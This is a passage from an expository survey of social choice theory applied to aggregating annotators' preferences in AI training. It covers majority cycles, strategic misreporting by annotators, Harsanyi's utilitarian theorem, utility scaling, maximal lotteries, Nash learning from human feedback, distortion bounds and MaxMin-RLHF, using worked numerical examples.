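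Preferences may also have a structure that prevents cycles. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every rival. The pet answers lie on such a line, from no methods (A) through mild ones (B) to methods without warnings (C). A cycle needs a group that ranks them C, A, B because they want full instructions or none and dislike the compromise most. Sen found a weaker condition that also prevents cycles: for any three options, everyone agrees that one of them is not the best, or not the middle one, or not the worst. Nobody in the pet example ranks B last, so no mix of such people could produce a cycle.

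This may cover a good share of annotators' disputes. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disagreement, and each person plausibly has an ideal length. But answers also differ in tone, caution and detail, and preferences over several such qualities need not fit one line. A rule that depends on the line has no guarantee for prompts where preferences don't fit one. Discussion may lead people to see a question along a shared line, and experiments in which citizens discussed an issue before voting are consistent with this, but annotators mostly work alone.

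Even the Pareto condition has exceptions. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them. A developer could disregard agreement between annotators whose reasons are incompatible, but pairwise comparisons don't record reasons.

### How often cycles occur

If three people each rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible combinations). In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle.

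The chance of a cycle rises quickly with the number of answers. If three annotators rank 99 answers at random, and the answers are divided into 33 separate trios, each trio has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle. The chance that no trio contains a cycle is therefore (17/18)³³, about 15%. Including cycles that span different trios, the chance of at least one cycle is more than 85%. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards, this probability approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but in the theorem only the list of answers grows.

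The theorem assumes that annotators rank the answers independently and without ties. Their rankings may be completely random, or they may follow the Luce model. In that model, each answer has a weight, and a person fills the places in a ranking one at a time, choosing among the remaining answers with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay between fixed limits no matter how many answers there are.

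Under the Luce model, the chance that a person ranks X above Y is w(X) / (w(X) + w(Y)), where w is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each score equal to ln w, so one set of scores describes the whole population, and if the weights all differ, the population's preferences contain no cycle. The majority verdicts of a small panel can still form cycles, but for a fixed list of answers these would disappear as the panel grew. They are a good reason to distrust majority labels from three or five annotators. They don't show that people's values are cyclic, because the model has no groups with different outlooks, like those in Condorcet's example, that could sustain a cycle in a large population.

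Majority cycles are rare among voters, appearing in surveys for only one of 253 elections in 59 countries. Elections usually offer a handful of parties, often arranged roughly from left to right, while a prompt can have thousands of possible answers that differ in many ways. Annotators' preferences therefore probably contain more cycles than voters' do. However, Liu and colleagues note that in practice annotators rank only a few answers to each prompt, so most of the cycles in their theorem would never appear in training data.

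### What the reward model can tell apart

A reward model can find a cycle in its data only if it represents the answers involved differently. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer turns that list into a score, so two answers with the same embedding get the same score.

Dong and colleagues measure how much worse a reward model predicts people's choices than a perfect predictor would. They prove that this excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

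Excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from distinctions the embedding misses, and the agreement cost comes from disagreements the model can detect but no set of scores can fit. Richer embeddings reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, so Dong and colleagues argue that a richer embedding may do harm and that the best size depends on the data. In their tests on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations, the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

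Their three-answer example suggests a different reading. The answers form the two-to-one cycle above, and each answer either has or lacks each of two features. If the embedding keeps only the first feature, two of the answers look identical, which hides the cycle, and the whole loss, about 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss. If the embedding keeps both features, the cycle is visible, but the best scores are still all equal. The loss is the same, but it now counts as agreement cost.

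More generally, if a richer embedding keeps every distinction that a simpler one made, the final layer can ignore the new distinctions, so the best achievable total cannot get worse. Where the total rose in the experiments, the cause must be the way the scores were fitted or a distinction that the larger embedding lost. A high agreement cost is also not evidence of cycles, since the pet example has no cycle and the fitted model still gets all three comparisons wrong.

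Dong and colleagues are right that the embedding is part of the aggregation rule. If a reward model can't distinguish an answer that mentions Pell Grants from one that doesn't, people who disagree about the two answers have no influence on how it ranks them.

### When annotators can gain by lying

Everything so far assumes that people report their preferences honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no voting rule can guarantee honest reporting if it always picks exactly one winner, accepts every combination of rankings, lets at least three different options win, and has no dictator. Under any such rule, there is some situation in which a voter gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

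In a majority vote between two options, voters have no reason to lie, since voting against their favourite can't help it win. Annotators usually compare two answers at a time, but they can still have a reason to lie because a pooled reward model links the comparisons. A judgment about B and C also affects whether the model scores A above B.

In the pet example, 55 of the 100 people like A best, but B wins with a Borda score of 0.725 to A's 0.55. If 36 of the 55 falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.545 and A wins. If all 55 do so, B falls to 0.45 and C rises to 0.50. The reward model then scores C, which has no warnings, above B, which has them, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

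To manipulate the result, A's supporters need only guess that B is the main rival and mark it down whenever it appears. Defenders of ordinary voting rules reply that manipulation takes detailed knowledge of other people's votes, and that for some rules even finding the most effective false vote is computationally hard, but neither is much of an obstacle here.

Paid annotators have little reason to misreport their preferences to sway the outcome. They may never use the finished model, and someone who checks their work can catch odd answers, though checking also gives them a reason to report what they think the checker wants. The theorem matters more for people who care how the model turns out, such as campaigners who rate a chatbot's answers about abortion or volunteers in a public consultation on its rules. A company will attract more of these people the more openly it invites the public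 to shape its models.

Methods that record strength of preference are also open to exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two answers, and the table adds names for the features. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. The balanced answer scores ½ on both, and the detailed answer scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. The method picks the answer with the higher total score.

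| | Balanced answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true value | ½ | ¾ |
| Second annotator's true value | ½ | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | ¾ |
| First annotator's value when pretending to hate warmth | 0 | ¾ |
| Total after the lie | ½ | ¾ |

The first annotator gets the answer they prefer by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one annotator overrules any number of others by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values but that is abundant in the answer they want.

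### The cost of making honesty safe

A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, meaning one under which annotators never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of annotators. This is because a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two answers. The fixed annotator's favourite answer may be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to everybody. With a thousand annotators, the method could lose 99.9% of the available value.

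Strategyproof rules remain limited even when they can choose at random. Gibbard proved in 1978 that any such rule must be a mixture of rules that depend on only one person's preferences and rules that can only choose between two fixed options. The simplest is random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and picks their favourite option. If each person's favourite is worthless to everyone else, and they all share a second choice that they like nearly as much, random dictatorship still picks one person's favourite over the shared second choice.

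Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions and allowing a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, describes each answer by a known list of numerical features and works as follows:

1. From each annotator's comparisons alone, estimate how much weight that person puts on each feature. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE, meaning the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.
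2. Draw a margin of error around each person's estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, allowing for every estimate within the margins.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median limits what an annotator can achieve by exaggerating. Suppose five annotators give warmth weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the average and the median are both 1. If the annotator at 3 claims 300, the average rises to 60.4 but the median stays at 1. If the annotator at 0 instead claims 5, the median moves to 2, which is further from what that person wants.

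Some incentive to lie remains because the method has to estimate the weights. The most an annotator can expect to gain is proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. If everyone is honest, the policy's average value falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

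√(d/k) + k × c × √(d/n)

where c measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as annotators join, but the second grows. To keep the second term from growing when the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. This is an upper limit, so a real project might need fewer.

The method also assumes that each person's values are a weighted sum of the known features, and that the model can set every feature independently. But an answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. The proof that the policy approaches the best one also treats the median as close to the average, which requires opinions to be spread fairly evenly around the middle. If 70% of users don't care whether a college-admissions chatbot mentions Pell Grants and 30% care a great deal, the median weight is zero, however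 many annotators the developer hires. The method keeps a few people from swaying the result by exaggerating a need, but here it would also ignore the real need of the 30%.

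## Weighted sums of utilities and how to set the weights

Adding up people's utilities, unlike taking a median, takes into account how much each person has at stake. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a group has to add up its members' utilities if it decides rationally and respects their unanimous preferences.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four premises:

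- Each person ranks prospects by expected utility, meaning the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The collective ranks prospects by expected utility too.
- Everyone, including the collective, agrees on the probabilities.
- If every person finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the collective. If someone also finds it strictly better, so does the collective.

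It follows that the collective's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights.

The utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we set the utilities of these at 1 and 0. If they like a strawberry exactly as much as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, strawberries have a utility of 0.7.

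*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people, Ann and Bob. U(a, b) is the collective's utility when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, and U(0, 0) is set to 0.

**Separate the two people.** Compare two coin flips. One gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0 in both. Neither has a preference between the flips, so the collective has none either, and

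½U(a, b) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b)

which simplifies to U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).

**Find the weights.** While Bob stays at 0, only Ann has anything at stake, so the collective must rank prospects as she does. By the definition of her utility, Ann is indifferent between a for certain and a probability a of her best outcome. So U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0), and likewise U(0, b) = b × U(0, 1). Therefore

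U(a, b) = a × U(1, 0) + b × U(0, 1)

where U(1, 0) is Ann's weight and U(0, 1) is Bob's. ∎

This version assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer breaks that assumption. The theorem still holds without it, but several sets of weights may then fit the same collective ranking.

### Why people cite the theorem for AI

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to a hypothetical AI that acts for all of humanity. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The essay argues that an AI that maximizes anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities may make a choice that is worse for everyone.

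Adding a term for equality to a sum of utilities can lead an AI to pick an option that everyone affected likes less. Suppose an AI scores an outcome as the sum of two people's utilities minus half the gap between them. It can give both people 0.4, or it can flip a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both people prefer the coin because each expects 0.5 from it. The AI scores the sure option at 0.8 and either result of the coin at 0.5, so it picks the sure option.

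An egalitarian can reply that the coin is certain to leave somebody with nothing, and that neither person's preference takes this into account. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to reject unanimity about prospects, though they can still respect unanimity about outcomes that are certain. The theorem therefore doesn't refute egalitarians, but they have to give up unanimity about prospects.

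The other premises are also open to doubt. Many people's choices don't follow expected utility, as the Allais pattern in Ellis and Huang's experiment showed. The usual reply is that an AI should serve the more consistent preferences people would have on reflection, but then it is serving somebody's model of those preferences. The argument also depends on people sharing the same probabilities, which the two men who each expected to win their duel did not. The essay also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Without that assumption, an AI could raise the sum by creating people who are easy to please or by changing what existing people want.

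### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise that collective preferences should follow expected utility. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to a treatment and there is only one dose. The sum of utilities is the same whichever patient gets it, so it is also the same if a coin decides. Yet many people think flipping a coin is better than giving the dose to one of them without one. Expected utility rules out this preference, because a lottery between two equally good outcomes is never better than either.

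A commenter on the LessWrong essay derives the preference for a lottery from bargaining. Two parties want to use the universe for incompatible purposes, and if they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that gives each a 50% chance leaves both better off than fighting would, while one that picks a side for certain leaves the other side worse off. So if the AI must make nobody worse off, it has to prefer the lottery to either sure result.

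Defenders of the theorem often reply that losing a fair draw and being passed over without one are different outcomes, so a patient may assign them different utilities. That preserves the premise, but a developer would then need to learn people's preferences about procedures as well as about answers. Another reply is that a decision-maker who strictly prefers to flip a coin should want to keep flipping. Each time the coin chooses a patient, they face the original choice again, unless the earlier flip gives them a reason to accept its result.

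In the two-party case, the parties could also flip the coin first and then build an ordinary utility maximizer for the winner. The commenter who raised the case objects that the parties would then have to work out the whole compromise themselves. The resulting AI would have only the winner's values.

### Whether these utilities measure wellbeing

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, argued that even if Harsanyi's theorem is right, its sum of utilities may not measure total wellbeing. The utilities are based on choices between gambles, and people may turn down a gamble because the prize would add little to their lives or because they dislike risk.

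Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. If two people each have a wellbeing of 5, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the sum is only 3.16, although total wellbeing is the same. Maximizing the sum of utilities then favours the worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. The square root also means that each person would take any sure wellbeing above 2.5 over a coin flip between 10 and 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is important in its own right that, under Harsanyi's premises, the right attitude to inequality between people matches the right attitude to risk within one life.

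Greaves thinks the dispute with Sen and Weymark is mostly about words. Calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another could refer to its width, surface area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. "Wellbeing" may have been similarly vague before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but there may have been no fact about whether one improvement was twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise and then proved something about it, much as physicists had to decide what "mass" meant after Einstein.

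This is a good defence of Harsanyi against the charge of confusing two quantities, but it is less useful to a developer, who still needs a reason to choose one precise meaning over the others. Health economists, for instance, ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which assumes that wellbeing adds up over time. Another method counts the smallest improvements a person can notice, so the same raise in income counts for more if it goes to someone who notices smaller changes. Under the method based on gambles, a person's caution about risk affects how much their gains count.

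### Setting the weights

Greaves accepts the separate criticism that the theorem supports only a weighted sum. The 0 and 1 on each person's utility scale are arbitrary, so the theorem doesn't determine whether Ann's weight should equal Bob's or be a thousand times larger.

In another argument, Harsanyi considered what a rational observer would choose given an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes. Even with equal chances, the observer has to decide whether being Ann with an apple is better than being Bob with a strawberry, which is the comparison the developer was missing.

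One common solution is to rescale everyone's utilities in the same way and then add them. Range scaling sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Variance scaling divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so that everyone's utilities have the same spread. The Nash bargaining solution instead treats the decision as a negotiation. It chooses the option that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get if they failed to agree.

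Suppose an office assistant has to order the same lunch for 100 people from a list of ten dishes. If it orders nothing, everyone gets a utility of 0.

| Dish | Each of 55 people | Each of 45 people | Total, range scaling | Total, variance scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five hot dishes | 1 | 0 | **55** | 117 |
| Sandwiches | 0.52 | 0.52 | 52 | 133 |
| Salad | 0 | 1 | 45 | **140** |
| Any of three other dishes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

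For the same people with the same tastes, the three methods choose different lunches. Range scaling picks a hot dish. Variance scaling picks salad, because the 45 people care about only two of the ten dishes. Their utilities have a standard deviation of 0.32, against 0.47 for the others, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each of them about 46% more weight. Nash's method picks sandwiches, because any dish that gives somebody no gain makes the whole product zero.

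The result also depends on the list of options. If the assistant deletes the three dishes that nobody wants, variance scaling switches from salad to a hot dish, with scores of 152 for the hot dish, 143 for sandwiches and 123 for salad. Range scaling can go wrong in a similar way. If the list gains a dish that the 45 people find as far below the hot dishes as salad is above them, rescaling halves the gap they report between salad and a hot dish. In AI training, which answers are sampled would therefore affect how much each person counts.

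Range scaling also rewards people for pushing all their ratings to 0 or 1. Variance scaling discourages this, because extreme ratings have a larger spread and so get scaled down more. But it works reliably only if people agree about how likely each option is.

Bargaining avoids the problem of units, since multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the winner unchanged. But different bargaining solutions can give different answers. Suppose two departments share an assistant for ten hours a day, and one can use at most five hours while the other can use all ten. Nash's solution gives each five hours. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, or about 3.3 hours and 6.7 hours.

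A party can also gain by making threats. If the larger department can credibly threaten the smaller one with a loss equivalent to 20 hours, the smaller department's fallback becomes so much worse that Nash's solution gives all ten hours to the larger one. A developer who used bargaining to combine users' values would have to choose the fallback, and that choice would largely decide who benefits.

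### What comparisons cannot reveal

All these methods start from utilities, but annotators mostly supply comparisons. In the pet example, 55 people rank the answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Here is one set of utilities that fits those rankings. We assume the scale is comparable between people.

| Answer | Each of the 55 | Each of the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 55 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | **78** |
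| C | 0 | 0.5 | 22.5 |

Here is another.

| Answer | Each of the 55 | Each of the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | **91** |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 50.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 40.5 |

As in the Pell Grant example, the ballots are identical in both cases. But B is best in one and A is best in the other, so no voting rule can pick the best answer both times.

Asking people about gambles would distinguish the two tables for the 55 but not for the 45. In the first table, the 55 would give up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were above 60%. In the second, they would do so at any chance above 10%. The 45 would answer every gamble the same way in both tables, because their second set of utilities is the first rescaled to run from 0.8 to 1. That rescaling can still change the result. B wins in the first table, but if the 45 switch to their utilities from the second table and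 the 55 keep theirs, A beats B by 91 to 78, even though nobody would answer any gamble differently.

Halpern and colleagues explain why pooled comparisons don't determine which option has the higher average utility. This holds even though real annotators are inconsistent, and their inconsistency might indicate how strongly they prefer one option. Suppose 60% of people pick X over Y three times out of four, and the other 40% pick Y seven times out of eight. X then wins exactly half of all comparisons (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group scores X higher by ln 3, about 1.10, and the smaller group scores Y higher by ln 7, about 1.95. The average across everyone favours Y by 0.12. If X and Y are swapped, the average favours X by the same amount, but X still wins half the comparisons.

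Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if the population contains at least two types of people, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons which answers have the highest average score, however many comparisons it collects.

They also give an argument for sums that doesn't rely on Harsanyi. Comparisons never reveal a person's zero point. Suppose one person scores X at 2 and Y at 5, and another scores X at 4 and Y at 3. A rule that maximizes the lowest score picks Y, by 3 to 2. Adding 10 to both of the first person's scores changes none of that person's choices, but the same rule then picks X, by 4 to 3. A sum favours Y both times. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums are unaffected by such shifts.

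The argument still requires a common unit, which comes from assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in score. Someone who chooses consistently is therefore treated as caring a great deal, even if they don't. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights for different people, but they say the choice is a social question and that a policymaker might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged groups.

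### What richer questions recover

The simplest improvement is to record which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report two studies showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing views. With two comparisons per person, a developer can recover the whole mix of preference types if people's preferences have a simple structure, such as a weighted sum of known features. The developer could then maximize average utility or any other measure, including one that favours the worst off.

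A developer learns less without that structure. Suppose they know nothing about the features and ask each person to choose between X and Y twice. In the 60/40 population, people repeat their answer 69% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. This reveals the disagreement, but the mirror-image population also repeats itself 69% of the time, so the developer can't tell which answer has the higher average. Asking a third time would distinguish the two populations, because 25.4% of people pick X every time in one and 27.7% do in the other. In practice people remember what they said, so a developer learns less from repeated answers than these figures suggest.

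A more demanding design has a representative of every type label each pair. Shirali and colleagues found a way to learn the highest-average policy from such data without training a separate reward model, but it uses only the pairs on which every type agrees. In a panel of five that mirrors the 60/40 population, the chance that all five pick X is 0.75³ × 0.125², or about 0.7%, and the chance that all five pick Y is 0.25³ × 0.875², or about 1.2%. The ratio between these chances is e raised to the sum of the five score differences, so unanimous panels pick the answer with the higher total more often. But 98% of panels are split and go unused. They prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the split panels.

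The researchers tested the idea on chatbot data relabelled by three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous labels. Averaging the scores of a separate reward model for each type would use all the data but require more computation.

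Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a model where each person has hidden utilities for the answers, such choices reveal essentially everything about how those utilities vary across the population, again under structural conditions. Letting people say they have no preference would also help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when annotators must pick one of two answers, an even split may come from lasting differences between people, from people who would have chosen neither, or from both.

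Developers could also record how long each choice takes. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold for one option, which happens faster when the preference is stronger. If people with no preference take ten seconds on average, those who favour X by three to one take 9.1 seconds and those who favour Y by seven to one take 7.7. Faster choices tend to come from people who care more. They prove that weighting choices by their timing recovers the average preference even when each anonymous person makes only one choice.

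The paper's test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the average person's preferences, the method scored about 0.998, while ordinary fitting reached at most 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is consistent but small, since ordinary fitting was already nearly perfect for this task.

Their method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A careful person who deliberates over every choice would look like someone who hardly cares, so response times allow comparisons between people only if this assumption holds. Comparing two long chatbot answers adds reading time, which varies with the reader and the text. The paper discusses ways to relax both assumptions, but its experiments don't involve chatbot answers.

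The most direct approach is to ask people how strongly they feel, as the PRISM survey did with its sliders. This works only if people use the scale in similar ways and report honestly. In the first of the two pet tables, B wins by 78 to 55 because the 55 people who prefer A still rate B at 0.6. If they all rate B at 0 instead, A wins by 55 to 45. The other 45 can't reverse this by rating C at 0, since they already give B the highest rating and A the lowest. Once both groups exaggerate like this, the ratings give the same information as a count of first choices.

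## Rules that represent disagreement instead of averaging it

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions or for different users. A developer therefore doesn't have to choose a single answer to each prompt, and can use a rule that also sets how often the model gives each answer and which users receive it.

### Maximal lotteries

A lottery, in this setting, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. To compare two lotteries, draw an answer from each and ask a random person which they prefer. If P(X, Y) is the share of people who prefer X to Y, the majority margin of X over Y is

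M(X, Y) = P(X, Y) − P(Y, X)

A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more. In a game where two players each pick a lottery and the payoff is the margin, a player who picks a maximal lottery never loses on average, even if the opponent knows the choice. At least one maximal lottery always exists. To confirm that a lottery is maximal, it is enough to check it against each single answer, since every other lottery is a mixture of those.

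Take three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle, so that two-thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each winning margin is 1/3. If the model gives the answers with probabilities a, b and c, its average margins are:

- against A: (c − b)/3
- against B: (a − c)/3
- against C: (b − a)/3

All three can be zero or more only if a, b and c are equal, so the model gives each answer a third of the time.

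In the pet example, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, a margin of 0.10, so a model that always gives A never loses. Any lottery that sometimes gives another answer loses to A by 0.10 times the probability it puts on B and C. The maximal lottery therefore always gives A, and removing the hopeless answer C does not change this.

When the margins in a cycle differ, the outputs get different probabilities. In Mishra's three-output cycle, the margins are 0.10 for output 1 over 2, 0.50 for 2 over 3, and 0.40 for 3 over 1. Each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the model gives output 1 50% of the time, output 2 40% of the time and output 3 10% of the time. Output 1 is the most likely even though only 30% of people like it best, because output 3, the only output that beats it, loses heavily to output 2.

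A maximal lottery reflects disagreement only when the majorities form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer A to every rival, the model always gives A, and the other 49% never see the answer they prefer. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

### Nash learning from human feedback

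*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned the margin game into a training method. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. This model doesn't have to score each answer, so it can represent a cycle. Unlike a pooled reward model's scores, its estimate for A against B doesn't depend on how often the training data included C.

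The language model then learns by playing against versions of itself:

1. The current model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. An opponent, built from the same model, writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first answer.
4. The training algorithm treats this chance as the reward and makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The opponent changes along with the model, and the process repeats.

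A model that mostly gives B would learn to switch to A, then to C, then back to B if it trained against an exact copy of itself. Munos and colleagues instead use an opponent that is either a blend of the current model and the starting model or a running average of past versions. For the blend, they prove that training settles at the equilibrium of a game that penalizes drifting from the starting model. The proof covers a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every answer. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) lets the blend range from pure self-play to a fixed opponent.

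In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested self-play on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. They asked it to name a favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons per test. In one population, 40% of people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and 60% ranked them blue, red, green. Standard RLHF taught the model to say red almost every time, despite the majority for blue, but taught it to say blue when green was removed from the list. Self-play led to blue in both cases. When the population's preferences formed a three-way cycle, self-play gave each colour about 33% of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. The model is now dated, and naming a colour is far simpler than giving advice, but both algorithms behaved as voting theory predicts.

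### Distortion: the cost of seeing only comparisons

Comparisons don't measure how much people care, so any rule that relies on them can miss the answer with the highest average utility. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the rule may deliver only a fifth of the best achievable average.

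Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out this ratio for several training methods. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number η multiplies the difference in utility and so sets how sharply choices follow preferences. The table compares the results they prove for Nash learning and for a pooled reward, with no limit on how far the trained model may move from its starting point.

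| η | Chance of picking a perfect answer over a worthless one | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit on distortion of a pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When people choose very consistently (large η), Nash learning's distortion is about η/2, while the pooled reward's is between about η and about η²/4. In the worst case, the pooled reward is therefore at least about twice as bad as Nash learning, and possibly much worse.

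More reliable choices make the problem harder because their totals carry less information about how strongly people prefer an option. When choices are noisy, someone who slightly prefers X picks it a little more than half the time, and someone who strongly prefers it picks it much more often. When choices are reliable, both people pick X nearly every time.

The limit for Nash learning has a short proof. If two answers are worth u and v to a person, the person's expected margin between them is g(u − v), where g(t) = 2 / (1 + e^(−ηt)) − 1. Between 0 and 1, this curve starts with slope η/2 and then flattens, so it lies below the line (η/2)t and above the line g(1)t. It follows that, for any u and v between 0 and 1,

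g(u − v) ≤ (η/2) × u − g(1) × v

Let N be the average utility of the Nash policy and B that of the best policy. The Nash policy has an average margin of zero or more against every rival, including the best policy, even though nobody knows which policy that is. Averaging the inequality over people and answers gives

0 ≤ (η/2) × N − g(1) × B

so B/N is at most η / (2 × g(1)). For large η, g(1) is close to 1. ∎

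If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a better ratio. In one example, η is 5, and 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group nearly always picks the special answer, and everyone else picks against it about 51% of the time, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer's average utility is 0.025, against 0.010 for each of the others, but the data can't be used to identify it. With a long list of answers, a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

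The gap between the methods widens when the trained model must stay close to its starting point. Suppose most people like C best and slightly prefer A to B, while a tiny minority loves B. The starting model almost never gives C, so the choice is between A and B. If the training data mostly compare A and B with C, the majority rejects both nearly every time, and the minority's votes can lift B's score above A's. The model then gives B, even though most people prefer A. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from a pooled reward can grow exponentially with η in such cases, while Nash learning keeps the same limit as before. Their construction requires training comparisons between answers very unlike the starting model's own, and it is still unknown whether the loss is as bad when the two match.

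These ratios describe worst cases, and they depend on where the scale starts. If every answer were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no rule could have a distortion above 2. Nash learning also isn't better for every population. Two utility tables fit the pet ballots. In the first, Nash learning's choice, A, gets 55 points out of a possible 78. In the second, the pooled reward's choice, B, gets 50.5 out of a possible 91.

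### Protecting the worst-off group

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to keep a majority's preferences from overriding a minority's. The method groups annotators by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. It then trains one policy to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups, regardless of their sizes.

In the first utility table, B gives the 55 people 0.6 each and the 45 people 1 each, while A and C each leave one group with nothing. In the second, A gives the groups 1 and 0.8, while B leaves the 55 with 0.1. A model that has to give the same answer every time would therefore choose B in the first case and A in the second, which are also the options with the highest totals. A model that can vary its answer would give A 29% of the time and B 71% in the first case, so each group would average 0.71. In the second case, it would give A 82%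 of the time and B 18%, so each group would average 0.84.

Max-min gets both cases right only because the tables give each group's zero point, which can't be determined from comparisons. If a developer working from the second table set each group's worst answer to 0, max-min would pick B, whose true total is 50.5, over A, whose true total is 91.

A small group with extreme views can also steer the result. If the first table gains one person who values C, the answer that lists methods without warnings, at 1 and both A and B at 0, the max-min policy for the 101 people gives A 32% of the time, B 23% and C 45%. Everyone's average falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

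A developer can soften the max-min rule by setting a floor under each person's welfare and maximizing total utility while keeping everyone at or above it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, max-min is the special case where the floor is as high as possible. The solution still maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their floor.

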